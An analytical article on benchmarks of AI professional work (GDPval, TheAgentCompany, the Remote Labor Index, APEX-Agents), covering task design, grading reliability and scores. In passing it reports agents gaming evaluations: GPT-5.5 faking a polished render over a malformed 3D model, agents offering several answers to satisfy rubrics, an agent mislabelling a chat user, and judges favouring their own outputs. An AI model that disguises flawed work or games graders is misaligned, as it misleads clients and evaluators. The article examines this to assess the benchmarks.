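A model can lose a comparison because its work was dangerous or because the expert's was slightly more polished. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", meaning the work was usable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". About 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", which covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought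 GPT-5's version was better.

GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons. If the sample was typical, roughly 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, including about 2% that would have been catastrophic. The remaining 82% were usable, assuming that every win and tie was. GPT-5 would therefore score about 39% if its work had to match an expert's, and about 82% if it only had to be usable.

The assumption about wins is generous, however, because nobody checked the winning deliverables in the same way, and some may have won despite serious errors. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* quoted a judge who found some "minor errors to correct" even in an output that they thought looked like the work of a professional company with staff. Nobody rated the severity of the experts' own mistakes either, so it is unclear how often a professional's work would have counted as catastrophic.

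### Later scores

OpenAI has reported much higher win-or-tie rates since then:

| Model | Announced | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 39.0% (later given as 38.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was the largest, and ties account for much of it. The appendix to OpenAI's announcement separates clear wins from ties and also gives a result for comparisons in which graders were not allowed to call a tie. The shares of ties and losses below were calculated by subtraction.

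| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins with no ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 67.6% |

The win-or-tie rate rose by 32.1 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Thinking, but clear wins rose by only 14.3 points. The win rate with no ties allowed rose by 23.9 points and is perhaps the fairest summary. GPT-5.2 still did better than the human experts by any of these measures, since it won far more often than it lost. Ties made up 21.1% of comparisons, so a model that won as often as it lost would have a win-or-tie rate of about 60.6%, and GPT-5.2 was ten points above that.

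The reason ties became six times as common is less clear. Graders should find it harder to choose as models approach the experts' level, but they may also have received different instructions or declared ties more freely. OpenAI stated that human experts judged GPT-5.2's work and did not mention a change in how they graded it. It also noted that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked, so the tools had probably improved as well as the model.

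The next increase is similarly complicated because GPT-5.4 ran at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2 had, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*. The improvement probably doesn't reflect only graders' taste, though, because the mean score on OpenAI's internal set of investment banking spreadsheet tasks also rose, from 68.4% to 87.3%.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports the latest official figure, 84.9% for GPT-5.5. It also lists 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not say who graded the work for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, or whether the test still used the original 220 tasks. It announced no change to the graders or the tasks, so the scores are probably comparable, but this is harder to establish than it was for GPT-5.2. If the test still had 220 tasks, the 1.9-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could easily be noise.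 The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, below the standard model.

OpenAI then stopped featuring the benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, reports results on other tests of professional work, such as AutomationBench, but gives no GDPval score. Patwardhan and colleagues had argued that GDPval would have no upper limit, because stronger models' work could eventually replace the human experts' work as the standard of comparison. In its published scores, however, OpenAI always compared models with the human experts. A model that wins or ties 84.9% of those comparisons has little room left to improve its score, and because graders disagree, even a model that was always slightly better than the experts would score below 100%.

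## Simulated companies and paid freelance projects: earlier tests of agents

Agents were doing badly at office work more than a year before APEX-Agents. When each benchmark launched, the best agent tested failed more than three-quarters of the tasks at TheAgentCompany's simulated software firm and nearly all of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index result seems to conflict with GDPval, where models came close to matching human professionals.

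### TheAgentCompany's simulated office

The invented firm has four internal websites: GitLab for code, ownCloud for documents, Plane for tracking projects and RocketChat for messages. The agent has its own computer with a browser, a code editor and a command line. When it needs information that isn't in the files, it can message colleagues such as David Wong, the finance director. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays all of them, using profiles that describe each person's role and projects.

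Of the 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and eight in other areas. Xu and colleagues wrote the tasks themselves, which took 20 people about 3,000 hours. Most of the writers had software backgrounds, though two human resources and administrative professionals helped with the office tasks. The finance tasks are therefore probably less realistic than those Mercor's bankers wrote, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks may not match what companies do.

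In one finance task, the agent fills in part of IRS Form 6765, which US companies use to claim a tax credit for research. It has the firm's accounts, a file of researchers' wages and the official instructions, but two of the questions are ambiguous and it has to ask Wong about them. The 16 answers on the form are worth five points and contacting Wong is worth three. The score therefore depends partly on how the agent got its answers, which a rubric for the finished form would not measure.

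Agents earn little credit for tasks they only partly complete. Xu and colleagues describe an agent that moves unfinished jobs into the next work period and notifies the people responsible, but fails to run a test script and never writes the report. It earns four of the eight points, but its partial completion score is 25%, half its share of the points, because it didn't pass every checkpoint.

The table gives the results for five models. The last column, calculated as twice the partial score minus the completion rate, comes closest to Mercor's mean score.

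| Model | Tasks fully completed | Partial completion score | Average share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.3% | 36.4% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 19.0% | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 24.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models available in December 2024. Its completion rate equals the best Pass@1 on APEX-Agents 13 months later, although a newer model achieved that on different tasks. Its average share of points is nearly twice its completion rate, so the choice of measure matters here too. On the tasks it failed, Claude earned only about 27% of the points on average, so it usually wasn't just one checkpoint away from success.

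Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 26 of the 69 software engineering tasks, but only two of the 15 in administration and one of the 12 in finance. Xu and colleagues suspect that developers concentrate on coding, which has plenty of public training data, while companies keep their administrative and financial records private. The agents probably also failed because they handled websites poorly. Gemini completed only nine of the 70 tasks that required ownCloud. Agents using the main harness, OpenHands, often got stuck there because they couldn't close a welcome pop-up, and failures of that kind don't show how well an agent understands accounting.

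Other failures involved contacting simulated colleagues and had little to do with websites or professional knowledge. A colleague told one agent to introduce itself to Chen Xinyi next, but the agent ended the task without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to question on RocketChat, so it gave a different user that person's name. Mistakes like these can't occur in a test that requires a single written response.

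### Projects bought from freelancers

For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues bought completed work instead of commissioning new tasks. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and paid an average of $41 per sample. Each project included a brief, the input files and the finished work. Freelancers usually also reported the time and price. After screening, the set had 240 projects, including a few dozen from other sources.

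The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, but the medians were 11.5 hours and $200 because a few projects were very large, up to 450 hours and $22,500. Much of the work is visual or technical, such as video, 3D modelling, graphic design, games and architecture. One client wants five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and the 3D models. Another wants three bathroom designs, six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment and detailed plans for one of them.

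Evaluators decide by majority vote whether a client would accept the AI's deliverable. They overlook small flaws if the freelancer's version has similar ones, and they can stop as soon as they find a critical fault. An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, while a GDPval comparison took more than an hour.

The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but chance inflates this figure even more than it inflates GDPval's 71%. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of deliverables would agree about 94.2% of the time.

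The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every acceptance, and two of them reviewed deliverables from 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. With a sample that small, the rate of wrongful rejection could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the top score at launch. The best agent's true score could therefore have been several points higher, but still low.

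Manus, a commercial agent, achieved that top score of 2.5% by succeeding on six of 240 projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on five each, GPT-5 on four, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent on three and Gemini 2.5 Pro on two. These differences are too small to support a ranking. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it tended to succeed on the cheaper ones.

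Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' reasons for rejection into four categories, and a deliverable could fall into more than one. Of the AI deliverables, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% had missing or incomplete parts, 17.6% had corrupt, empty or unusable files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. One agent supplied eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents' few successes included sound effects for a retro video game, Halloween-themed advertisements and interactive charts.

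### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagreed

GPT-5 tied with or beat professionals in about 39% of comparisons on GDPval, but its automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 1.7%. Differences between models can't explain this gap, since both results are for the same model.

The type of work probably explains much of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues excluded most legal work for privacy reasons, and they left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. The second exclusion is sensible in a test designed to track progress, but it means that the 2.5% figure does not estimate the share of freelance work that AI could do. It also weakens their claim that the projects are "highly representative" of remote knowledge work. GDPval includes plenty of writing and research, and OpenAI did not remove occupations because models were good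 at them.

File formats are closely tied to the type of work. A model can produce a memo or a spreadsheet largely by writing text and code, but it has to look at an animation or a building plan to check it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to verify their own work, particularly in architecture, games and web development. On GDPval, by contrast, graders cited unusable files in only about 1% of comparisons.

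Project size may partly explain the difference, since the median project took more than twice as long as the median GDPval task, and GDPval found lower win rates on longer tasks. However, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a July 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, found that agents' success rates did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. There were too few successes at launch to test this. Current agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but can finish some digital art or coding in minutes, so hours of human work are a poor guide to what they can do.

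The Remote Labor Index's standard for accepting work is stricter than GDPval's in one way and looser in another. A deliverable can win on GDPval because the professional's version was worse, even if no client would pay for either. Mazeika and colleagues prevent this by including only projects in which the freelancer's work was good enough for the client. But their evaluators can accept work that is slightly less polished than the freelancer's, which would normally lose on GDPval. The difference in standards is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between 39% and 1.7%. The choice of projects and the files they require are more likely explanations, though nobody has tested this by marking GDPval's tasks to the Remote Labor Index's standard.

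### Scores in late 2026

The Remote Labor Index is no longer stuck near zero. Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that runs the evaluations, publishes the ranking. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with an automation rate of 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%. The successive leaders were:

| Best agent | Ranking | Automation rate | Equivalent number of projects |
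|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 21.25% | 51 |

Opus 5.5 was one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the leaderboard uses only the 230 private projects. But the scores match whole numbers of projects out of 240, so they seem to include the ten public projects, which developers could train on. Including them could add at most 4.2 percentage points to a score.

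Some reports, including the newsletter Import AI (2026), give 16.1% for Fable 5. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explained in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. A rate of 16.1% means Fable 5 had succeeded on 35 of those. The later figure implies that it also succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

Better models explain only part of the rise in scores since launch. At launch, an agent could spend up to $30 per project, and sessions in the computer-use harness ended after an hour by default. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because of its higher prices. The larger budget is not far below the $200 that a median project cost from a freelancer. The Center for AI Safety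 reported that the critic improved results, but without a run of the launch models in the new harness, nobody can tell how much of the gain it explains. Better models clearly explain some of the gain. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had the same budget and much the same tools but scored 8.3% and 6.3%, and Fable 5, with its larger budget, scored 15.8%.

TheAgentCompany's results are much older. Xu and colleagues presented the benchmark at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2025, and the newest model in their paper is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which completed 30.3% of the tasks. Current models would presumably do much better. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) reused the simulated firm's websites as the basis for a new benchmark with a large set of specialised tools.

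### Checkpoints, required facts and a client's acceptance

Whether an agent's work counts as finished can depend heavily on who or what judges it, as one project on the Remote Labor Index shows. A client wants an existing engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut (pointed oval) stone, and needs a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold. Checkpoints could confirm that the agent had changed the stone and exported the model, while a rubric could require the right cut and both metals. Fable 5's ring might do well under either system, but the Center for AI Safety considered it unprofessional because the prongs holding the stone were crude, and said a client would not accept it.

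Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics for individual projects, but found that work could meet the listed requirements and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They settled on client acceptance as the standard instead. For financial models, this may be a weaker test than a rubric, because an evaluator who spends 11 minutes on a deliverable could easily miss a wrong growth rate that they would catch at once if a rubric gave the correct figure.

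Judging acceptance is also harder to automate. The Center for AI Safety built a judge agent that opened and inspected both deliverables, and tuned it to match people's overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. For one bathroom project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive view while its 3D model was malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model. A judge that looks accurate on older models can therefore accept far too much work from better ones. This result doesn't discredit Mercor's judge models, because checking whether a memo contains a particular figure is a much easier job.

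TheAgentCompany and the Remote Labor Index, like GDPval, give agents tasks in which someone has already decided what to produce. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that the tasks in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could automate whole professions. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed contact with a client and told the agents not to ask questions. TheAgentCompany does make agents consult simulated colleagues, but its requests are meant to be clear enough that a person wouldn't need to ask for clarification.

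## Simulated projects with files and applications: APEX-Agents in January 2026

An APEX-Agents request also makes clear what to produce, but the agent must find the evidence itself. Each simulated project, which Mercor calls a world, holds 166 files on average, many of which are irrelevant to the task. In Mercor's earlier index, the expert who wrote the task had already done that search.

### How experts built the worlds

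Vidgen and colleagues first asked 227 financial analysts, consultants and lawyers how they spend their time. On average, respondents spent 47% of it on core work such as financial modelling or legal research. They spent the rest on meetings, messages, administration, learning and time they considered unproductive. The survey guided the choice of tasks, so even a perfect score would show ability only in the kinds of work that take up about half of these professionals' time.

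Teams of experts then simulated whole client projects. In one scenario, consultants at the fictional firm NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan a five-year international expansion for PureLife Wellness. Team members took roles such as partner and associate, and one played the client. Over five to ten days they emailed each other, did research, and produced spreadsheets, reports and slide decks. Foody and colleagues say the teams worked in Google Workspace and that Box, a file-storage company, advised on what a real firm's folders look like. Each project's files and messages were then used as a "world".

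The project files are deliberately untidy, and Brand and Burnham found duplicates and half-finished work for other projects among them. In one task, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The folder contains details of the breach and the relevant GDPR articles, but also privacy laws from outside the EU and files about an unrelated client. Brand and Burnham could not tell how closely this mess resembles a real office's, but they thought it probably made the test more realistic than one with only the necessary files.

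APEX-Agents has 10 banking worlds, 11 consulting worlds and 12 law worlds. Twenty-two of the 33 involve only invented organisations, nine put real companies in invented situations, and two do both. Every world has nine applications: calendar, chat, code execution, documents, file system, mail, PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Two banking worlds also have three applications for financial data. Mercor turned off web search to make results reproducible, so each world had to contain everything its tasks required.

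### Tasks and rubrics

Once a world was complete, experts wrote eight to 20 tasks for it, for a total of 480 across all worlds. They also wrote a reference answer and a rubric for each task. The rubrics have one to ten criteria, with an average of 4.06. Other experts later attempted 96 of the tasks independently, which led to some minor corrections. In total, 256 experts contributed to the project, with an average of 12.9 years' experience.

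| Job | Tasks | Criteria per task | Estimated hours per task | Tasks that require a file | Most common types of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 160 | 2.93 | 1.36 | 27 | Sensitivity analysis (46), discounted cash flow models (42) |
| Management consulting | 160 | 4.68 | 1.69 | 11 | Scenario and sensitivity analysis (35), survey and interview analysis (31) |
| Corporate law | 160 | 4.57 | 2.40 | 20 | Legal research (47), contract review (30) |

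Each task has far fewer criteria than in Mercor's earlier index because the rubrics include only what the experts considered essential. In one law task, a car company has challenged a 25% tariff in court, and the agent must say whether the company will win. One criterion requires the agent to answer yes, and the other requires it to explain that the emergency-powers statute used to impose the tariff does not authorise it. The rubric therefore requires a firm prediction on a pending case, where a lawyer would normally give odds.

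In 422 of the 480 tasks, the agent only has to reply with a written message. Another 39 require a new file, and 19 require changes to an existing one. Only six tasks involve a presentation, although the consultants in the survey spent 15.1% of their core working time preparing and giving presentations. APEX-Agents therefore mostly tests whether an agent can find and work out the right answer. A high score would be weak evidence that the agent can produce the slides or the contract that a client receives, even though Foody and colleagues describe the criteria as defining "client-ready" work.

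The experts also made the tasks hard for AI on purpose. While writing a task, they could run it on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise it based on the answers. This is a sensible way to avoid a test that models can already pass, but it skews the tasks towards what those three models got wrong. A Pass@1 of 24.0% is therefore not an estimate of how much of a junior banker's or lawyer's work an agent could do. Brand and Burnham note that nobody knows how far these revisions moved the tasks from ordinary work.

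### A price-to-earnings ratio from two files

Vidgen and colleagues published one banking task as a short example. The agent has to reply with the price-to-earnings ratio of Kenvue, the maker of Tylenol, to two decimal places. It must use the implied share price in the discounted cash flow model and the diluted earnings per share in the annual financials dated 23 December 2025.

A discounted cash flow model estimates what a company is worth from its forecast cash flows, so the implied price is what a share would be worth if the forecasts were right. The agent must find the model among the world's files, locate the implied price in it, then find the right set of financial statements and take the diluted figure, which counts shares the company may have to issue in future. Answers to other tasks in the same world put the implied price at about $17.485, which makes the earnings figure $0.54:

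17.485 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 32.38.

The rubric has one criterion, that the answer states a ratio of 32.38. The division is simple, but there are several ways to get a wrong answer that would look reasonable to a manager who didn't check the files. Kenvue's market price was about $17.25 in mid-December 2025, so an agent that used it instead of the implied price would report 31.94. An agent that used the implied price but rounded it to $17.49 before dividing would get 32.39, and would fail if the judge applied the criterion literally.

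Most tasks require more work than this, including many that also have a single criterion. In another Kenvue task, the agent must change sales growth in 2029 to the actual figure for 2023, and set long-term growth to one percentage point below the 30-year Treasury yield on a particular date. The agent then recalculates the model and reports its terminal value, the part of the valuation that comes from the years after the forecast. The only criterion is that this value is $67,213 million. An agent that found both inputs but put one in the wrong cell would score zero.

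### The harness

Mercor runs the agents in Archipelago, open-source software that it built for this purpose. Archipelago gives the agent a world to work in, supplies the loop in which it acts, and compares the world's files before and after the run. The loop follows a common design called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, and ends when the agent calls a tool to submit its answer. One step can include several tool calls, and a run that takes more than 250 steps counts as a failure. Vidgen and colleagues inspected such runs and found that agents were typically stuck repeating themselves by then.

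The nine standard applications have 63 tools in total, and the financial applications add another 187. Describing them all to the model would take up a lot of its context, the text it can process at one time. The agent therefore starts with only a planning list and some tools for finding other tools, then adds the ones it needs.

This saves space but requires extra calls. Across the 30,720 runs, agents added a tool about 200,000 times and inspected tools about 78,000 times. Managing tools therefore took about nine calls per run, or roughly a fifth of all tool calls. Agents ran code 256,000 times. No mail, chat or calendar tool was among the ten they used most, which suggests that most of the work was reading files and calculating.

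When a run fills 70% of the model's context, the harness summarises the history and keeps the last ten messages in full. This lets long runs continue, but the summary could omit a figure that the agent read early on.

Every agent received the same short standing instructions to use code for calculations, keep exact values unless the task required rounding, and attempt every task without asking for help. An agent that finds two versions of a valuation model therefore has to decide for itself which is current, whereas a junior banker would probably ask.

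Brand and Burnham suspected that this harness understated what models could do, because many of its tools are wrappers around Python libraries that models already know how to use directly. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, later found that two newer models had mean scores 4.8 and 7.4 points higher with only a command line than with only the application tools. This does not fully settle whether Mercor's harness understated what models could do, because it also let agents run code.

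### How reliable the judge was

The judge model was Gemini 3 Flash, set to low reasoning. For each criterion, it was given the request, the agent's output and a log of the agent's changes, but not the steps that led to them. A second model selected the part of the output to mark, such as the final message or an edited spreadsheet, and separate software extracted the contents of files.

To check the judge, experts graded outputs from three models on 60 tasks without seeing the judge's verdicts. The tasks had 249 criteria in total, so there were 747 verdicts to compare across the three models.

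| Experts' verdict | Judge said "met" | Judge said "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 208 | 4 |
| Not met | 7 | 528 |

The judge agreed with the experts 98.5% of the time, well above the 71.6% it would have reached on the same sample by always marking criteria "not met". It also correctly marked every criterion as met in all 480 reference answers.

However, the judge's error rate is higher per task than per criterion, because an answer counts towards Pass@1 only if the judge passes it on every criterion. The judge wrongly rejected 1.9% of the criteria that experts considered met. If those mistakes are independent, it would fail between 5% and 8% of fully correct answers to tasks with three or four criteria. That would lower a Pass@1 of about 25% by one to two points, partly offset by occasional wrong passes. Errors of this size could affect close rankings but not the overall finding that agents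 failed most tasks.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, also came first among the eight models on the leaderboard. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledged that it might favour its own answers, but argued that this risk was limited because the criteria were specific and the judge did not see how an answer was produced. In the sample, the judge marked 84 criteria for its own outputs and wrongly passed one. They reported this as a false positive rate of 1.2%, in line with the other agents. But they calculated that figure by dividing by all 84 criteria, whereas for their overall rate of 1.3% they divided only by the criteria that the outputs failed to meet. Calculated the second way, the rate for Gemini 3 Flash would be about 1.7%, and with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

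Specific criteria do not stop judges from favouring their own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on objective criteria that a program could verify. Most judges still made more mistakes in favour of their own outputs than in favour of unrelated models' outputs. GPT-5 was the worst, being 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code. Google's Gemma 27B was only 3% to 10% more likely to make such mistakes, depending on the test. Pombal and colleagues did not test any Gemini model.

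A bias like GPT-5's would have shown up even in Mercor's small sample, as about 15 wrong passes instead of one. A smaller bias could have gone unnoticed but would not have mattered much. If Gemini 3 Flash were 50% more likely to wrongly pass its own work, its Pass@1 would rise by at most half a point. That could account for part of its one-point lead over GPT-5.2, but not its lead of more than five points over the other models.

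A more serious weakness was that the criteria checked whether an output included the correct answer, so an agent could raise its score by offering several. Bennett and colleagues later called this scattergunning and revised the benchmark to discourage it.

### Scores in January 2026

Each agent attempted every task eight times. All the models ran with high reasoning where that setting existed.

| Agent | Pass@1 (95% interval) | Pass@8 | Pass^8 | Mean score |
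|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 24.0% (20.7–27.3) | 36.7% | 13.4% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23.0% (19.8–26.2) | 40.0% | 11.0% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 18.4% (15.5–21.3) | 34.0% | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18.4% (15.7–21.1) | 37.3% | 6.5% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 18.3% (15.4–21.3) | 31.0% | 7.7% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 15.2% (12.8–17.7) | 32.9% | 4.7% | 30.3% |
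| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI, open) | 4.7% (3.3–6.1) | 11.5% | 1.2% | 14.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, open) | 4.0% (2.9–5.2) | 14.4% | 0.3% | 11.5% |

These scores are now well out of date. Qwen4 Max scored 59.1% Pass@1 in late November 2026 on Artificial Analysis' outside rerun, the *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, and Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on the revised version. Vidgen and colleagues prohibit training on the published tasks, but outsiders cannot easily check whether developers complied.

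The difference between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 was not statistically significant, but both were significantly better than every other model. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 can be significant even though their intervals overlap, because the intervals mostly reflect which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. A harder set would lower every agent's score, so Vidgen and colleagues compared each pair of agents on the same tasks, which removes much of that shared uncertainty. In this test, the differences among Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were not significant, nor was the difference between the two open models, which scored far lower.

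Gemini 3 Flash surprisingly beat Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model from the same developer. The way experts wrote the tasks may partly explain this. They could test drafts on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but not on the two models that led the ranking. The three available models scored between 18.3% and 18.4%. If experts revised tasks until those three failed, the benchmark would be harder for those models than for others that make different mistakes. This effect is far from certain, because GPT-5.2 was newer than GPT-5 and would probably have done better anyway, and Grok 4 scored low without this handicap. But the possibility makes the ranking a weak guide to which of these models was best at professional work in general.

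Gemini 3 Pro was less consistent across repeated attempts than Gemini 3 Flash. It passed slightly more tasks at least once, but fewer than half as many on all eight attempts, where it also fell behind GPT-5. These results do not quite support Vidgen and colleagues' conclusion that agents differ little in consistency, which they base on the ranking staying the same as the number of required successes rises. For a task nobody will check, Gemini 3 Flash would have been clearly preferable to Gemini 3 Pro, by more than the gap in Pass@1 suggests.

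Extra attempts brought diminishing returns. The eighth attempt raised an agent's Pass@k by no more than one percentage point, so a few more would probably not have raised GPT-5.2's score of 40.0% by much.

The results also varied by job. The figures below are Pass@1.

| Agent | Banking | Consulting | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% |
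| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% |
| Grok 4 | 17.0% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.7% | 3.5% | 7.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.2% | 2.9% | 8.0% |

Each job has 160 tasks, so the leading agents' scores for each job are uncertain by about six points either way. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Flash in consulting could easily be due to chance. The larger patterns are more reliable. GPT-5.2 did no better than GPT-5 in banking but scored 10.4 points higher in consulting. The two open models had their best scores in law, where they could sometimes give the right conclusion and the reason for it without working through a spreadsheet.

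Banking has the fewest criteria per task, which should make it easier to meet them all. Consulting has the most, and five of the six commercial models did worst there. But law has almost as many criteria as consulting, and most models did better in law than in consulting. The number of criteria therefore explains only part of the difference in scores between jobs.

### How the runs failed

The next table divides the unsuccessful runs by how they ended. Each row adds up to 100% once the agent's Pass@1 is included.

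| Agent | Met some criteria | Met none | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.6% | 40.3% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.5% | 40.8% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% | 46.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.9% | 46.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% | 46.9% | 1.1% |
| Grok 4 | 34.3% | 50.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6% | 62.2% | 6.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.1% | 47.1% | 29.8% |

Each agent failed every criterion in at least 40% of its runs. Some of these failures reflect the rubrics, since 92 of the tasks (19% of the benchmark) have only one criterion and so offer no partial credit. But even if Gemini 3 Flash had failed all of those tasks, it would still have missed every criterion in about 26% of its runs on tasks with two or more. When an agent earned partial credit, it typically met just under half of the criteria. Most failed runs were therefore far from complete, although a single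 early mistake, such as using the wrong version of a file, can make several answers wrong.

Foody and colleagues wrote that many agents failed because they could not deal with ambiguity, find the right file or keep track of the whole task, not because they lacked capability. The published figures cannot confirm this because they show only how runs ended. The distinction is also doubtful, since finding the right file is one of the capabilities the benchmark is supposed to test.

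Mercor's *Expert data drives model performance* (Foody, Vidgen and Robinson, 2026) describes a different problem. In one task, a lawyer must check whether an S corporation's payments to shareholders comply with US tax law, which requires this type of company to pay shareholders in proportion to their stakes. GLM 4.6, an open model, found the schedule of payments and the tax returns but assumed, without checking, that the payments matched the stakes. It then wrote a professional-looking memo saying that the company was in substantial compliance.

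After further training on Mercor's data, the same model read the relevant sections of the tax code, ran several calculations and found that one shareholder had received too much in 2022 and 2024. The original version had found the payment records but failed mainly at checking. The post advertised the training data, and one example cannot show how common such failures are, but this one is particularly worrying because the memo gave readers no reason to suspect a mistake.

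Gemini 3 Flash scored 4.9 points lower on tasks that required a file than on those that required a message. The gap was 7.2 points for GPT-5.2 and 5.0 for Claude Opus 4.5. One would expect a drop, but only 58 tasks required a file, which is too few to measure how much harder it is for agents to produce documents. Each agent's score on them is uncertain by about nine points either way. Nearly half of these tasks were in banking, and they may have involved harder analysis as well as an extra step.

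### Longer runs and better runs

Kimi K2 Thinking took 92 steps per run on average, more than any other agent, and still had the lowest Pass@1. But that average doesn't reflect a typical run. If the 30% of its runs that timed out each used the full 250 steps, the other 70% averaged only about 25, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 24. Kimi's main problem was that it often got stuck, and a higher step limit would probably not have helped.

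Successful runs were also shorter than failed runs by the same agent on the same task. Vidgen and colleagues looked at 937 combinations of agent and task that had at least one success and one failure. The successful runs took about six fewer steps, made nearly six fewer tool calls, and were three percentage points more likely to use code at least once. They suggest that agents avoided going back to unproductive tools in the successful runs.

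A few failures that reached the step limit could produce the whole difference, so it does not show that an agent would do better if it stopped sooner. If 3% of failed runs took 250 steps instead of 40, the average for failed runs would rise by about six steps. Comparing median lengths, or leaving out the runs that reached the limit, would show whether ordinary failures were longer too.

Between agents, more work sometimes went with better results, but at very different costs:

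| Agent | Steps per run | Tool calls per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 55 | 5,315,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 45 | 1,042,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 | 27 | 467,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24 | 26 | 667,000 |
| GPT-5 | 34 | 31 | 1,011,000 |
| Grok 4 | 31 | 31 | 632,000 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43 | 26 | 1,635,000 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92 | 91 | 1,620,000 |

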